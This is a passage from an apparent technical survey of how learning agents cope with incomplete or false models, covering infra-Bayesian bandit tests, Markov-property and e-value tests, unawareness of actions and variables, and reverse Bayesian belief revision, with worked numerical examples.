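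They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which the agent's policy affects its surroundings before it acts. A transparent box holds 1, and an opaque box holds 10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box. Otherwise the opaque box is empty. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below, which is optimal. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so any planner that compared whole policies using the same formula would have made the same choices.

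The last test is the most informative because the agent has to learn which of two arms is better. One arm succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, each pull of the better arm also carries a small chance of a loss of 1,000, which is absent in a safe world. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 steps and a 1% chance of this loss per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent had a prior over which arm was better but none over whether the world was safe. The Bayesian agents had priors over both, and either took the action with the highest expected value ("greedy") or used posterior sampling.

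| Share of risky worlds | Agent and its prior for a risky world | Runs with a large loss | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian, no prior | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Posterior sampling, 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Posterior sampling, 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
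| 1% | Infra-Bayesian, no prior | 0.0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Posterior sampling, 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents whose priors were badly wrong, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent whose prior was right. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm in 99 of the 100 steps.

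The large advantage depends on an extreme prior. Once a greedy Bayesian agent knows which arm is better, it expects 0.7 minus 10 times its probability of a risky world from that arm, and 0.3 from the other. It avoids the better arm whenever that probability is above 4%, so a Bayesian agent that was unsure whether the world was risky would have been as careful as the infra-Bayesian one.

The true world was also among the Bayesian agents' hypotheses, with a weight of at least 1%. So the test covers a prior that gives the truth too little weight, whereas Kosoy and Appel designed the theory for agents whose hypotheses are all false. A better test would include a process that neither agent could represent fully, such as the irregular bits in the earlier sequence.

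A stateless proof of concept can show that the representation and the update work when implemented and that the agent behaves as the mathematics predicts. It shows little about multi-step planning, where the agent would have to calculate the value of every branch it did not take. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step problems, continuous states and large hypothesis classes as future work.

### Is the guarantee worth having?

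Kosoy calls the worst-case benchmark a weaker notion of regret, and Kosoy and Pathak say it is easier to meet than the usual comparison with the best choice in hindsight. In the test with the risky arm, for example, the infra-Bayesian agent earns 0.4 less than the best policy at nearly every step when the world is safe. It still has almost no regret against the worst-case benchmark, because it earns 0.3 per step, which is the most it can guarantee across its set of worlds.

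Proponents reply that the harder benchmark can be unattainable. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust MDPs in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. Proponents also argue that an agent with low regret against many hypotheses exploits a friendly environment, as the traffic program would if it considered the hypothesis that everyone goes to the beach. Whether the agent does so depends on which hypotheses it considers. An agent that puts the safe and risky worlds into one credal set has no narrower hypothesis to exploit, while one that treats them as separate hypotheses has to pull the dangerous arm to find out which is true.

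The agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis, so it doesn't have to give up because of a disaster it can't rule out, such as a fatal stroke in the next few seconds. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn to rely on that limit. A hypothesis under which the agent's actions make no difference adds the same amount to the value of every plan, so it doesn't affect the choice.

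In 2023, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* called the general guarantees then available "pretty weak", but considered it plausible that the theory was getting closer to the problem. The later bounds substantially address this weakness for bandits and episodic MDPs, where the agent gets a fresh start after every round or episode and so can recover from a bad action and learn from it. The bounds do not cover an agent that acts in one unbroken sequence and may make a mistake it cannot undo.

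Someone must still supply the hypotheses, and at least one must be true. Proponents answer that this demands much less than ordinary realizability. A common alternative adds a term to the regret bound for the distance between the environment and the nearest hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy object that this typically requires a good approximation in every state, while real models tend to work in some regions and fail in others. A credal hypothesis can leave the environment's behavior unspecified in the regions where models fail.

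This freedom weakens the guarantee. Suppose a new stadium might double the number of leisure trips on some days, from 600 to 1,200. A hypothesis that fixes the average at 600 would be false, and its regret bound would no longer apply. A hypothesis that allows any number from 600 to 1,200 remains true, and the best guarantee then comes from 20-second red lights on both leisure routes. The worst-case waiting time becomes 200 minutes instead of 150, and drivers wait 167 minutes on a day with only 600 leisure trips.

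## Detecting that the model leaves something out

If something like the new stadium makes an agent's model false, the agent needs a separate check to notice. Applying Bayes' rule is not enough, because the agent's belief can settle firmly on a false hypothesis.

### When the past helps predict the future

The modelled state is incomplete if the earlier history helps predict the next state even when the agent knows the current state and action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that observes its current camera image but not its velocity. The robot can be moving at different velocities when it sees identical images, so the same action can lead to different next states. Recent images would help the robot tell these cases apart.

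Suppose an agent cuts parts from metal that arrives in batches. Half the batches are good and half are bad, but the agent's model has no variable for quality. A cut succeeds with probability 0.9 in good metal and 0.1 in bad metal. Half of all cuts succeed in the long run, so the model gives every cut a 0.5 chance of success. But a success makes it 90% likely that the batch is good, which raises the chance that the next cut from the same batch succeeds to

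0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the quality instead varied independently from piece to piece, the chance that the next cut succeeds would stay at 0.5 after one success. The table gives this chance for each case, including one in between, where the quality has a 10% chance of switching after each cut.

| Last two cuts | Quality stays the same | Quality switches 10% of the time | Quality independent for each piece |
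|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Failure, success | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Success, failure | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Failure, failure | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Adding the last outcome to the state would improve the model in the first two cases but would not complete it, because the outcome before that still matters.

### The forward-backward test

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a test of the Markov property for recorded runs of states and actions. It relies on the fact that, if the state is complete, the error in predicting the next state is unrelated to anything that happened earlier. The test has five steps:

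1. Convert each state into numbers by taking cosines and sines of randomly weighted sums of its variables. With enough of these waves, the test can pick up differences in the whole distribution of the next state as well as in its average.
2. Divide the runs into groups. For each group, use the other groups to train a forward learner, which predicts the next state's waves from the current state and action, and a backward learner, which predicts the previous state and action's waves from the current ones.
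3. In the group left out of training, multiply the forward learner's errors by the backward learner's errors and average the products. Do this for several gaps in time between the two errors.
4. Scale the averages for the amount of data and take the largest.
5. Simulate how large this maximum would be by chance if the Markov property held. Reject the property if the actual maximum exceeds, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

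A simplified version for the metal example uses the outcome of the latest cut as the state and leaves out the waves. If a cut succeeds, the cuts before and after it each have a 0.82 chance of success. Their outcomes also tend to match because both depend on the same batch, so the product of the two errors averages 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.0576. With a complete state, the average product over 100 separate sets of three cuts would be within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time.

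Multiplying the errors also makes the test less sensitive to imperfect learners. The expected product is zero if either learner is exactly right, so when both are slightly wrong, the bias is roughly the product of two small numbers. This lets Shi and colleagues use flexible methods such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

The test's false alarm rate provably approaches the chosen level as the number or length of the runs grows, provided the learners improve fast enough. The data must also come from a fixed policy that uses only the current state. An agent that is still learning keeps changing its policy, so it would have to hold the policy fixed for a period to collect this data.

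Shi and colleagues find out how much history the state needs by adding earlier observations and actions one step at a time until the test no longer rejects the Markov property. If the test still rejects it at the longest history they try, they conclude that the process has a hidden state. In general, no fixed number of past observations makes such a process Markov.

They tried the test on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, whose blood glucose depended on the last four hours of measurements and treatment. With 10 to 20 patients and eight weeks of hourly data, the false alarm rate was close to its intended level in almost all cases once the state covered four hours. When the state covered less than that, the test detected the missing information more often as the number of patients grew.

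Shi and colleagues also ran their test on real records of six patients, with glucose, meals and exercise as the state and insulin as the action. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the Markov property holds, was 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068 for one, two, three and four hours of history. They stopped at four hours because that p-value was above their 1% threshold. Policies trained on four hours of history had an estimated value of −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour and −59.6 for ten.

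This supports including more than one hour of history but is weaker evidence for the exact number. Eight hours gave −54.9, almost as good as four, and at a 10% threshold the test would have rejected four hours too. The values are also estimates from the recorded data of six people, since no patient followed the new policies.

Another experiment used the Tiger problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and an agent that listens hears the correct side 70% of the time. As in the metal example, the hidden fact stays the same throughout a run. With 50 to 200 runs of listening and a 10% threshold, the test rejected the Markov property well over half the time in almost all cases. When Shi and colleagues added the tiger's position to the state, the false alarm rate was close to its intended level.

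In *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2023) later developed a version of the test for series with many variables, using neural networks to estimate the conditional distributions.

### Scoring the violation

A test of this kind gives a yes-or-no answer. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead measures how much the history improves predictions:

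1. Train a random forest to predict the next observation from the current observation and action, and keep its errors.
2. Fit two linear models to these errors. One uses the current observation and action, and the other also uses the two previous observations and actions.
3. On later data, compute the fraction by which the history reduces the squared error. If the history makes the error larger, set the score to 0.

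In the metal example, if quality is constant within each batch, the squared error would be 0.148 using the last cut and 0.115 using the last three, so the score would be about 0.22. If the quality of each piece is independent, the score would be 0.

Mysore tested the score on six simulated control tasks with policies from up to three learning algorithms, for 16 combinations. He added noise to the observations, with each error carrying over part of the previous one, so a larger carry-over should have raised the score. The score rose with the carry-over in seven combinations, fell in eight and showed no clear trend in one.

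He attributes the inverted cases to the random forest learning the noise pattern in the first step, which left nothing for the second step to find. He considers this most likely when there are few observed variables and the policy behaves very regularly. The number of variables can't be the whole explanation, though, because the score worked on CartPole, a pole-balancing task with four variables, but fell for one algorithm on Walker2d, which has 17.

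A low score is therefore weak evidence that the state is complete. On Pendulum, one algorithm's average reward fell from −166 to −1,191 when it trained with the strongest noise, yet the score fell as the noise became more correlated. The size of the noise may explain some of the lost reward, since more correlated noise also has a larger variance. The score has no proven false alarm rate, so a designer has to choose the threshold from experience.

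It worked well in a simpler test on CartPole, where the score rose from 0.000 to 0.421 when Mysore hid the velocities of the cart and the pole. With the velocities hidden, an ordinary policy earned 43 out of a possible 500, while a policy that also received the two previous observations earned the full 500.

### Checking a whole class of hypotheses

An agent may also want to know whether any hypothesis in its class fits the data. One method is a posterior predictive check. The agent draws a hypothesis from its current belief, simulates a record of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. It then compares some feature of the real record with the same feature of the simulated ones.

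Suppose the agent in the metal example assumes one fixed success rate and has made ten cuts from each of 20 batches. The number of successes per batch has a standard deviation of about 1.6 in its simulations but about 4.1 in the real data, because most real batches have either about nine successes or about one. The total number of successes would still be close to the simulated totals, since the agent fitted its success rate to that total. The check can therefore only find errors that affect the feature the agent chooses to compare.

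Testing the model repeatedly as data accumulate makes a false alarm more likely. Applying an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points in a growing record gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide the error rate among them, for example by running ten tests at 0.5% each.

A running test based on e-values can be checked any number of times. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain it as a series of bets against the model. A gambler starts with 1 and stakes all her money on each observation. Each bet must never lose more than she has, and must not make money on average if the model is right. If the model is right, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by an inequality Jean Ville proved in 1939. An agent can therefore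 check after every observation and reject the model when the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Suppose the agent makes two cuts from each batch and bets that the second will have the same result as the first. Its model gives this a probability of 0.5, while the rival explanation gives it 0.82. The best bet multiplies the agent's wealth by 0.82/0.5 = 1.64 if the results match and by 0.18/0.5 = 0.36 if they differ. If the model is right, these factors average 1, but wealth tends to shrink. If quality is constant within each batch, the logarithm of wealth grows by 0.22 per pair on average, so wealth takes about 14 pairs to reach 20.

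This works because the model gives exactly one probability for each outcome. To test a class of hypotheses instead, the agent can divide the probability that a rival gave to the whole record by the highest probability that any hypothesis in the class gives it. If the true hypothesis is in the class, it gives the record at most that highest probability, so the ratio never exceeds the wealth from betting against the truth, and the false alarm guarantee still holds. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan introduced this method in 2019 and called it universal inference.

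For example, the agent assumed that a risky action had a success rate of either 0.2 or 0.9, when the true rate was 0.6. A rival model could start with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely and update after each try. If 12 of the first 20 tries succeed, the record is 134 times as probable under the rival model as under a rate of 0.9, and 550 times as probable as under a rate of 0.2. The e-value is the smaller ratio, 134, so the agent can reject both hypotheses.

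*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) uses the method to test whether a series of successes and failures has a fixed success rate. Its rival model averages over all models in which the chance of success depends on the previous outcome. In the earlier example where action 1 succeeded on odd trips and failed on even ones, an agent that kept taking that action could use this rival to reject every fixed rate on the tenth trip. With a rival that predicted exactly this alternation from the start, the agent could have done so on the fifth.

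The rival can also miss a pattern completely. If the outcomes always alternate between two successes and two failures, the previous outcome alone does not help predict the next, and the e-value tends to zero. A rival that uses the last two outcomes would detect the pattern. *Testing exchangeability* therefore suggests dividing the initial stake among rivals that use more and more past outcomes.

The rival can be a neural network, as long as each of its predictions is fixed before the agent sees the outcome. A poor rival makes the test less likely to detect a real omission but doesn't raise the false alarm rate. If the agent fitted the rival to the whole record first, the rival would nearly always look better than the class. Comparing the two on new data avoids this problem for a single comparison, but an agent that keeps checking still needs the running version of the test. The false alarm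 guarantee also holds when the agent changes its policy, because each bet is about the next state given the action the agent took.

Bayesians often compare models with a Bayes factor, which divides the average probability of the data under one class of models by the average under another. The e-value guarantee holds for a Bayes factor when the model under test is a single distribution, but generally not when it is a class. Averaging over the class can give the data a much lower probability than the true hypothesis does, which makes the evidence against the class look too strong.

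To limit false alarms, an agent that tests repeatedly usually needs a higher threshold than one that tests only once. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower this threshold by choosing a maximum number of observations in advance. The agent may stop earlier, but if it continues past the maximum, the limit on its false alarm rate may no longer hold.

### What no test can find

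No test can detect a feature that has not yet varied. If all the metal has come from one good batch, 90% of the cuts succeed, and a fixed success rate of 0.9 fits the record. A thousand cuts without a change are evidence only that changes are rare. If the metal had a 0.3% chance of turning bad after each cut, a thousand cuts would still pass without a change about 5% of the time.

A missing variable can also vary constantly without being detectable in the data. Suppose each piece's quality is independent of the others, and the agent can use a slower method that succeeds 60% of the time whatever the quality. If it can't see the quality, it should always use the slower method. If it could inspect each piece first, it would cut the good ones the usual way and the rest the slower way, and succeed 75% of the time overall. The record of cuts contains no evidence of this gain, because the model's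 predictions are already correct.

Some departures from the model can't be detected even though they affect what the agent observes. *Testing exchangeability* gives the example of a series in which only the first outcome has a different probability. One observation isn't enough to reveal the difference, and later ones add no evidence of it. An agent therefore has to decide which kinds of departure to look for.

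When a test rejects the model, the cause may be a missing variable or a change in the environment. Suppose 90% of the first 500 cuts succeed and 10% of the next 500 do. The metal's quality may have switched once, or the cutting tool may have broken, so that cuts now fail in any metal. Shi and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities do not change, so they attribute a rejection to missing information. In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) instead assume that the state is complete and test whether the values of the best actions change over time.

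Either explanation could fit Li and colleagues' main application, in which phone messages encourage medical interns to be more active. The messages may work less well as the interns get used to them. Li and colleagues treat this as a change over time and estimate that allowing for it adds about 100 steps a day per person in some medical specialties. But a model whose state included the number of messages already received could describe the same decline with fixed transition probabilities.

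A rejection also doesn't identify the missing variable. A chance of 0.82 after a success could result from the quality of the metal, the temperature of the workshop or the skill of whoever is on shift. All three would produce the same record if they persisted in the same way. The agent can add past outcomes to its state without knowing the cause, but it needs other measurements, or information from someone who knows the workshop, to identify the cause.

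With enough data, a test will also reject a model over an error too small to matter. For example, the betting test would need about 15,000 pairs of cuts to detect that a success raises the chance of another from 0.50 to 0.51, and this finding would not change the decision to use the slower method.

### How a policy hides the evidence

In the original example, where quality is constant within each batch, an agent that gives ordinary cuts a 0.5 chance of success will always use the slower method, which succeeds 60% of the time, and so learns nothing about the metal. If it tried one ordinary cut in each batch of ten pieces and kept making ordinary cuts only if that one succeeded, it would average 6.89 successes per batch instead of 6.

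Random behaviour doesn't always reveal that a model leaves something out. In Mysore's CartPole test with the velocities hidden, the violation score was 0.421 under a trained policy but only 0.002 under a random one. Mysore suggests that the trained policy stays in a narrow range of situations where the missing velocities matter more.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) studies how the policy affects a different kind of check, which compares two estimates of the value of each observation-action pair. One estimate adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of what comes next, which assumes that each observation is a complete state. The other averages the returns that actually follow. The two estimates agree in an MDP, so a difference between them, called the lambda discrepancy, indicates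 that the observations are missing information.

One of their examples is a maze in which the colour of the first square shows whether the goal is up or down at a junction far ahead. The agent sees only the colour of its current square. Suppose blue means up, and the agent goes up with probability 2/3 whatever the first colour was. After a blue start, the average of actual results gives a 2/3 chance of reaching the goal. The other method gives 1/2, because it values the junction without regard to the first colour. If the agent goes up or down with equal probability, both methods give 1/2 and the discrepancy vanishes.

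Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy produces a discrepancy, almost every policy does, so a small random change to a policy that produces none will almost surely create one. The discrepancy may still be too small to measure. If the agent in the maze goes up with probability 0.51, the two estimates differ by only 0.01, and the agent would need around 10,000 runs from a blue square to distinguish this reliably from chance.

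In some environments, the discrepancy is zero for every policy even though the agent needs memory. In one example from the paper, the agent sees two colours in turn, and the right choice depends on whether they match. Neither colour alone helps predict the reward, so the two estimates agree. Giving the agent almost any randomly chosen one-bit memory produces a discrepancy. The discrepancy shows that the agent needs memory but not what to remember, so Allen and colleagues train a memory to make the discrepancy smaller. On four large benchmark problems, this worked significantly better than training an ordinary recurrent network, which also has memory.

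Deliberate experiments can produce evidence that the agent's usual policy would not. In the metal example, the agent could make two ordinary cuts at the start of each of 14 batches. If its model is right, it should expect 28 × 0.1 = 2.8 fewer successes than with the slower method. If the quality is constant within each batch, the agent can gain 0.89 successes in every later batch, enough to make up for that loss after about four.

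An experiment can also rule out some explanations. If two cuts from the same batch usually give matching results, but the last cut of one batch and the first of the next usually don't, the cause probably changes with the batch. Workshop temperature would then be an unlikely explanation, unless it also changed whenever a new batch arrived. To check this, the agent could keep two batches open and alternate between them on the same day.

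## Acting before and after a missing feature is discovered

An experiment may show that something changes with each batch of metal, but the agent can use this finding only if its model has a variable for whatever changes. Lacking that variable is a different problem from not knowing its value. In the earlier case where the quality of each piece is independent of the others, an agent that knows about quality but can't see it can calculate that inspection would raise its success rate from 60% to 75%. It should therefore inspect if the penalty for doing so is less than 0.15 successes per piece. An agent with no variable for quality has no reason to inspect, even if there is no penalty.

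Such an agent may still suspect that its model leaves something out, and it can then go looking.

### Searching for unknown actions

Halpern and colleagues represent the search by an action called explore, which the agent can take in any state. Exploring doesn't change the state, but it may make the agent aware of an action it didn't know it had. In chess, for example, exploring means thinking. D(j, t) is the probability that exploring in a state reveals a new action when j actions remain to be found there and the previous t − 1 attempts there found nothing.

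The chance of success, D, can rise, fall or stay the same as t grows, depending on the search. It rises for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because each failure leaves less surface to check. It falls for someone looking for a proof, because each failure makes them doubt more that one exists. It stays the same if each exploration tests a random candidate from a fixed list.

An action is hardest to find when it is the only one left, so the results depend on D(1, t). Suppose this is 1/(t + 1)², which gives the first attempt a chance of 1/4 and the second 1/9. The chance that the first T attempts all fail is

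(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(T + 1)²) = (T + 2) / (2(T + 1))

which is always more than one half. If the known action pays 1 per step and the missing one pays 2, no policy can average more than 1.5 in expectation. Knowing that exactly one action is missing and that it pays 2 doesn't help. A mathematician may likewise know what a proof would be worth without knowing the proof.

In general, the chance that T attempts all fail is at most exp(−Ψ(T)), where Ψ(T) = D(1, 1) + … + D(1, T). If Ψ(T) grows without limit, the agent will almost surely find the missing action and can learn to act near-optimally. If Ψ(T) stays below some limit and no single attempt is certain to succeed, the agent may never find the action, so no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) adds that the agent can learn in polynomial time exactly when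 Ψ(T) grows at least as fast as some positive multiple of ln T.

Halpern and colleagues' algorithm, URMAX, extends an earlier one called RMAX. RMAX assumes that any action it has not yet tried often enough will earn the maximum reward, so it keeps trying unfamiliar actions until it knows what they do. URMAX treats exploring in the same optimistic way. With N states and a permitted failure probability of δ, it explores in a state until Ψ reaches ln(4N/δ), then stops exploring there. For ten states and δ = 0.05, this threshold is 6.68, which requires the following amount of exploration:

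| Chance of success, D(1, t) | Explorations needed in each state |
|---|---|
| 0.01 every time | 669 |
| 1/(t + 1) | about 1,220 |
| 1/((t + 1) ln(t + 1)) | about 10¹⁵⁷ |
| 1/(t + 1)² | no number is enough |

In the third row the agent can learn in principle, but it needs exponential time.

URMAX does not need to know the number of states or actions, or the largest possible reward, because it starts with low guesses and raises them. It does need to know D, which is a strong requirement. The theorem depends on how D behaves after a very large number of failures, and the agent can't learn this from a finite record of failures. It has to work this out from an understanding of the space it is searching.

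Halpern and colleagues give learning to fly a helicopter as a case where this is realistic. The designer can divide the possible controls into a finite list, and random tests from that list have a constant chance of success, so learning takes polynomial time but may still be slow. In Rong and colleagues' version for robots, an action is a sequence of basic movements. Ten basic movements give 111,110 possible sequences of up to five movements. If only one useful sequence remains and the agent tests sequences at random, the threshold of 6.68 requires about 743,000 tests in each state.

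Rong and colleagues applied the framework to a humanoid robot learning to walk. The robot found forward and backward gaits, some of them efficient and some resembling human walking. Its designer could describe every candidate movement in advance, so the robot only had to find out which were useful. This is a milder form of unawareness than having no idea of the action.

The theorem also uses long-run average reward, so the time an agent spends exploring doesn't lower its score. An agent that discounts future rewards should explore only if it is likely enough to find the missing action. Suppose γ = 0.9, the known action gives a reward of 1 per step, the missing one gives 2, and exploring gives 0. Keeping to the known action is worth 10. Exploring until the search succeeds, with a constant chance d at each step, is worth 18d/(0.1 + 0.9d). This is more than 10 only if d is above 1/9, or about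 11%. With the 1% chance in the table's first row, the agent shouldn't explore.

### Learning new variables and actions from an expert

A teacher can replace much of this search. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) studies an agent that starts out aware of only a few of the relevant variables and actions and learns of the rest from an expert. In a factored MDP, the state is a list of variables, and each variable's next value depends on only some of the others, called its parents. The agent can't observe variables or take actions that it is unaware of.

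One of their test problems has a robot that fetches coffee and gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. Three kinds of advice can widen the agent's model:

- A better action. If the agent is doing badly, the expert tells it that a different action would have been better at the last step. The agent may never have heard of that action.
- A variable that explains conflicting advice. The expert may say on one occasion that getting the umbrella would have been better than moving, and on another that moving would have been better. If the agent has no variable for rain, the two occasions can look identical to it, and the advice seems contradictory. It asks which variable differed, and the expert answers "rain".
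- A variable that explains an unexpected reward. If states that look identical give different rewards, the agent asks for a variable that affects the reward.

The expert names one variable at a time, since a full explanation might involve dozens that the agent doesn't know. The expert also lets the agent make some mistakes, volunteering advice only when a minimum time has passed since it last did so and either the agent's recent loss compared with the best policy exceeds a tolerance β or the current episode has gone on too long. Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss eventually falls to β or less, whatever the agent knew at the start. They assume that every variable matters to the best policy and that this policy eventually ends every episode.

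Adding a new action to the model is easy because the agent has no earlier experience of it and can start from a standard prior. Adding a new variable is harder because the agent's records do not include its past values, and estimating them would require repeated passes through the whole history. The agent could instead use only recent data to judge hypotheses that involve the new variable, but comparing hypotheses on different amounts of data tends to favour whichever has less.

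Innes and Lascarides instead turn the agent's old conclusions into a new prior. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that getting wet depends on location, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that it depends on nothing the agent knows. When it discovers rain, it moves a fraction ρ of each probability to a copy of the hypothesis that also includes rain. With ρ = 0.1, as in their experiments, the result is:

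| Getting wet depends on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Nothing known | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Location and rain | – | 0.08 |
| Rain | – | 0.02 |

The agent discards its old transition counts but keeps the probabilities it learned from them, stored as a small number of imaginary observations. Because that number is small, new data can override the old probabilities fairly quickly. The agent also keeps its estimates of each state's value, assuming that a newly discovered variable makes no difference until experience shows otherwise.

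The coffee problem has six variables and four actions, and the agent began with one of each. It converged on the best policy within 1,000 steps. A version that reset its model at every discovery also found that policy, but more slowly. With a more tolerant expert (β = 0.5 instead of 0.1), the agent typically never learned that it could get an umbrella. This hardly affected its total reward because staying dry was worth little.

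The other test was a factory that shapes, paints and connects parts. It has 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action. The agent began with four actions and one variable, which recorded whether the parts were connected, so it effectively treated connecting them as the only goal. As in the earlier test, it converged on the best behaviour, and did so faster when it kept what it had learned. The expert's tolerance mattered more here, presumably because the agent had more to discover.

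These results depend heavily on the expert, which Innes and Lascarides assume knows the true MDP completely, always cooperates and never makes a mistake. It must know the value of the best policy just to decide when to speak. An error would have lasting effects. If the expert wrongly recommends the umbrella on a dry day, the agent will later see a contradiction and ask for a variable to explain it. The expert could then truthfully name any variable that happened to differ between the two days, however irrelevant.

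Noisy rewards could cause a similar problem, because the agent treats two different rewards in the same apparent state as proof of a missing variable. This inference is valid in Innes and Lascarides' setting, where each state always gives the same reward. An agent with noisy rewards could use a statistical test for missing information before asking the expert. Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work, and their experiments don't measure how quickly performance falls as errors increase.

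### Keeping the ratios of old beliefs

In the table above, the hypothesis that getting wet depends on location was four times as probable as the hypothesis that it depends on nothing known, both before and after the discovery of rain. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give axioms that lead to this rule. For any two events E and F that the agent could already describe, if π₀ is its belief before the discovery and π₁ its belief afterwards, then

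π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

Suppose an agent thinks a failed cut was caused by bad metal with probability 0.6 or a worn blade with probability 0.4. It then learns that a loose clamp can also cause failures, and gives that cause a probability of 0.2. It multiplies the old probabilities by 0.8, which gives 0.48 for the metal and 0.32 for the blade. If it later rules out the clamp, Bayes' rule returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. This scaling rule is therefore Bayesian updating in reverse, but it doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

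Karni and Vierø build the agent's possible states from the acts and consequences it knows about. A state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences make 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states, five of them new. Karni and Vierø give the example of Columbus, who presumably allowed for shipwreck, turning back and reaching India, but could not have allowed for an unknown continent. If the agent instead discovers a third act, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two, one for each consequence the new act could have.

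Karni and Vierø treat the discovery of a new link between known acts and known consequences as a separate case. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but did not think the bowls could contribute to the disease. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't raise a probability of zero, but in Karni and Vierø's theory the agent can do so by reducing the probabilities of the other states proportionally.

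Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes ordinary Bayesian learning as conservative, because it changes only the beliefs that the new information affects, and asks whether this principle extends to discoveries. One way to extend it is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, but a discovery can also bring evidence about those possibilities. Suppose the agent hears about the clamp from a mechanic who also shows it that the blade is badly worn, and such wear is three times as likely if the blade caused the failure as if something else did. The probabilities should then be about 0.29 for metal, 0.59 for the blade and 0.12 for the clamp. Metal, which was one and a half times as probable as the blade, is now half as probable.

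*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) answers this objection by separating the two changes. The agent first adds the new possibility, keeping the ratios between its old probabilities, then applies Bayes' rule to whatever else it has learned. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the agent has learned nothing else. Valenzuela-Stookey likewise generalises Karni and Vierø's result so that a discovery can rule out states the agent used to think possible.

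This reply works for the mechanic, but not when the discovery shows that the agent misjudged its old evidence. Suppose an agent initially thinks it equally likely that its cuts succeed 90% of the time or 50% of the time, and then nine of its first ten cuts succeed. Treating the cuts as independent, it computes odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of 90%. It then discovers that metal comes in good and bad batches, and that all ten cuts came from one batch. The hypotheses become "all batches are good" and "half of them are". This batch was almost certainly good, but the second hypothesis gave that a 50% chance, so the evidence supports odds of only 2 to 1. Keeping the old ratio would leave the agent far too confident, so it should keep its records where it can and recalculate.

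Philosophers disagree about whether to repair the rule or replace it. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani raises a problem for a general version of the rule and argues that no plausible restriction would fix it. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) replies that an agent whose awareness grows first revises the possibilities it considers, then extends its beliefs to cover them. Roussos argues that the first stage needs its own theory before anyone can state a rule for the second. The batch example supports this, since the agent has to decide what "cuts succeed 50% of the time" means in the new model before it can compare the old odds with the new ones.

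De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesianism can already handle discoveries, because becoming aware of something means drawing finer distinctions. An agent that had set aside a probability of 0.1 for "some other cause" could divide it between the clamp and causes still unknown, and leave its other beliefs as they were. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, also allow for an agent that knows it may be unaware of something. The agent reasons with "shadow propositions", which are placeholders that real descriptions can later replace. When a description replaces a placeholder, the relative probabilities of the agent's old beliefs may change.

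After discovering a new kind of outcome, an agent can keep the relative probabilities of the outcomes it already knew and still reserve some probability for further discoveries. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) studies an agent that draws objects one after another and may meet kinds it has never seen. Suppose the agent has drawn six of kind A and three of kind B, and gives the next draw a probability of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for a new kind. If it then draws a new kind, C, it could change these to 6/11 for A, 3/11 for B, 1/11 for C and 1/11 for another new kind, which keeps A twice as probable as B.

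### Planning around known gaps

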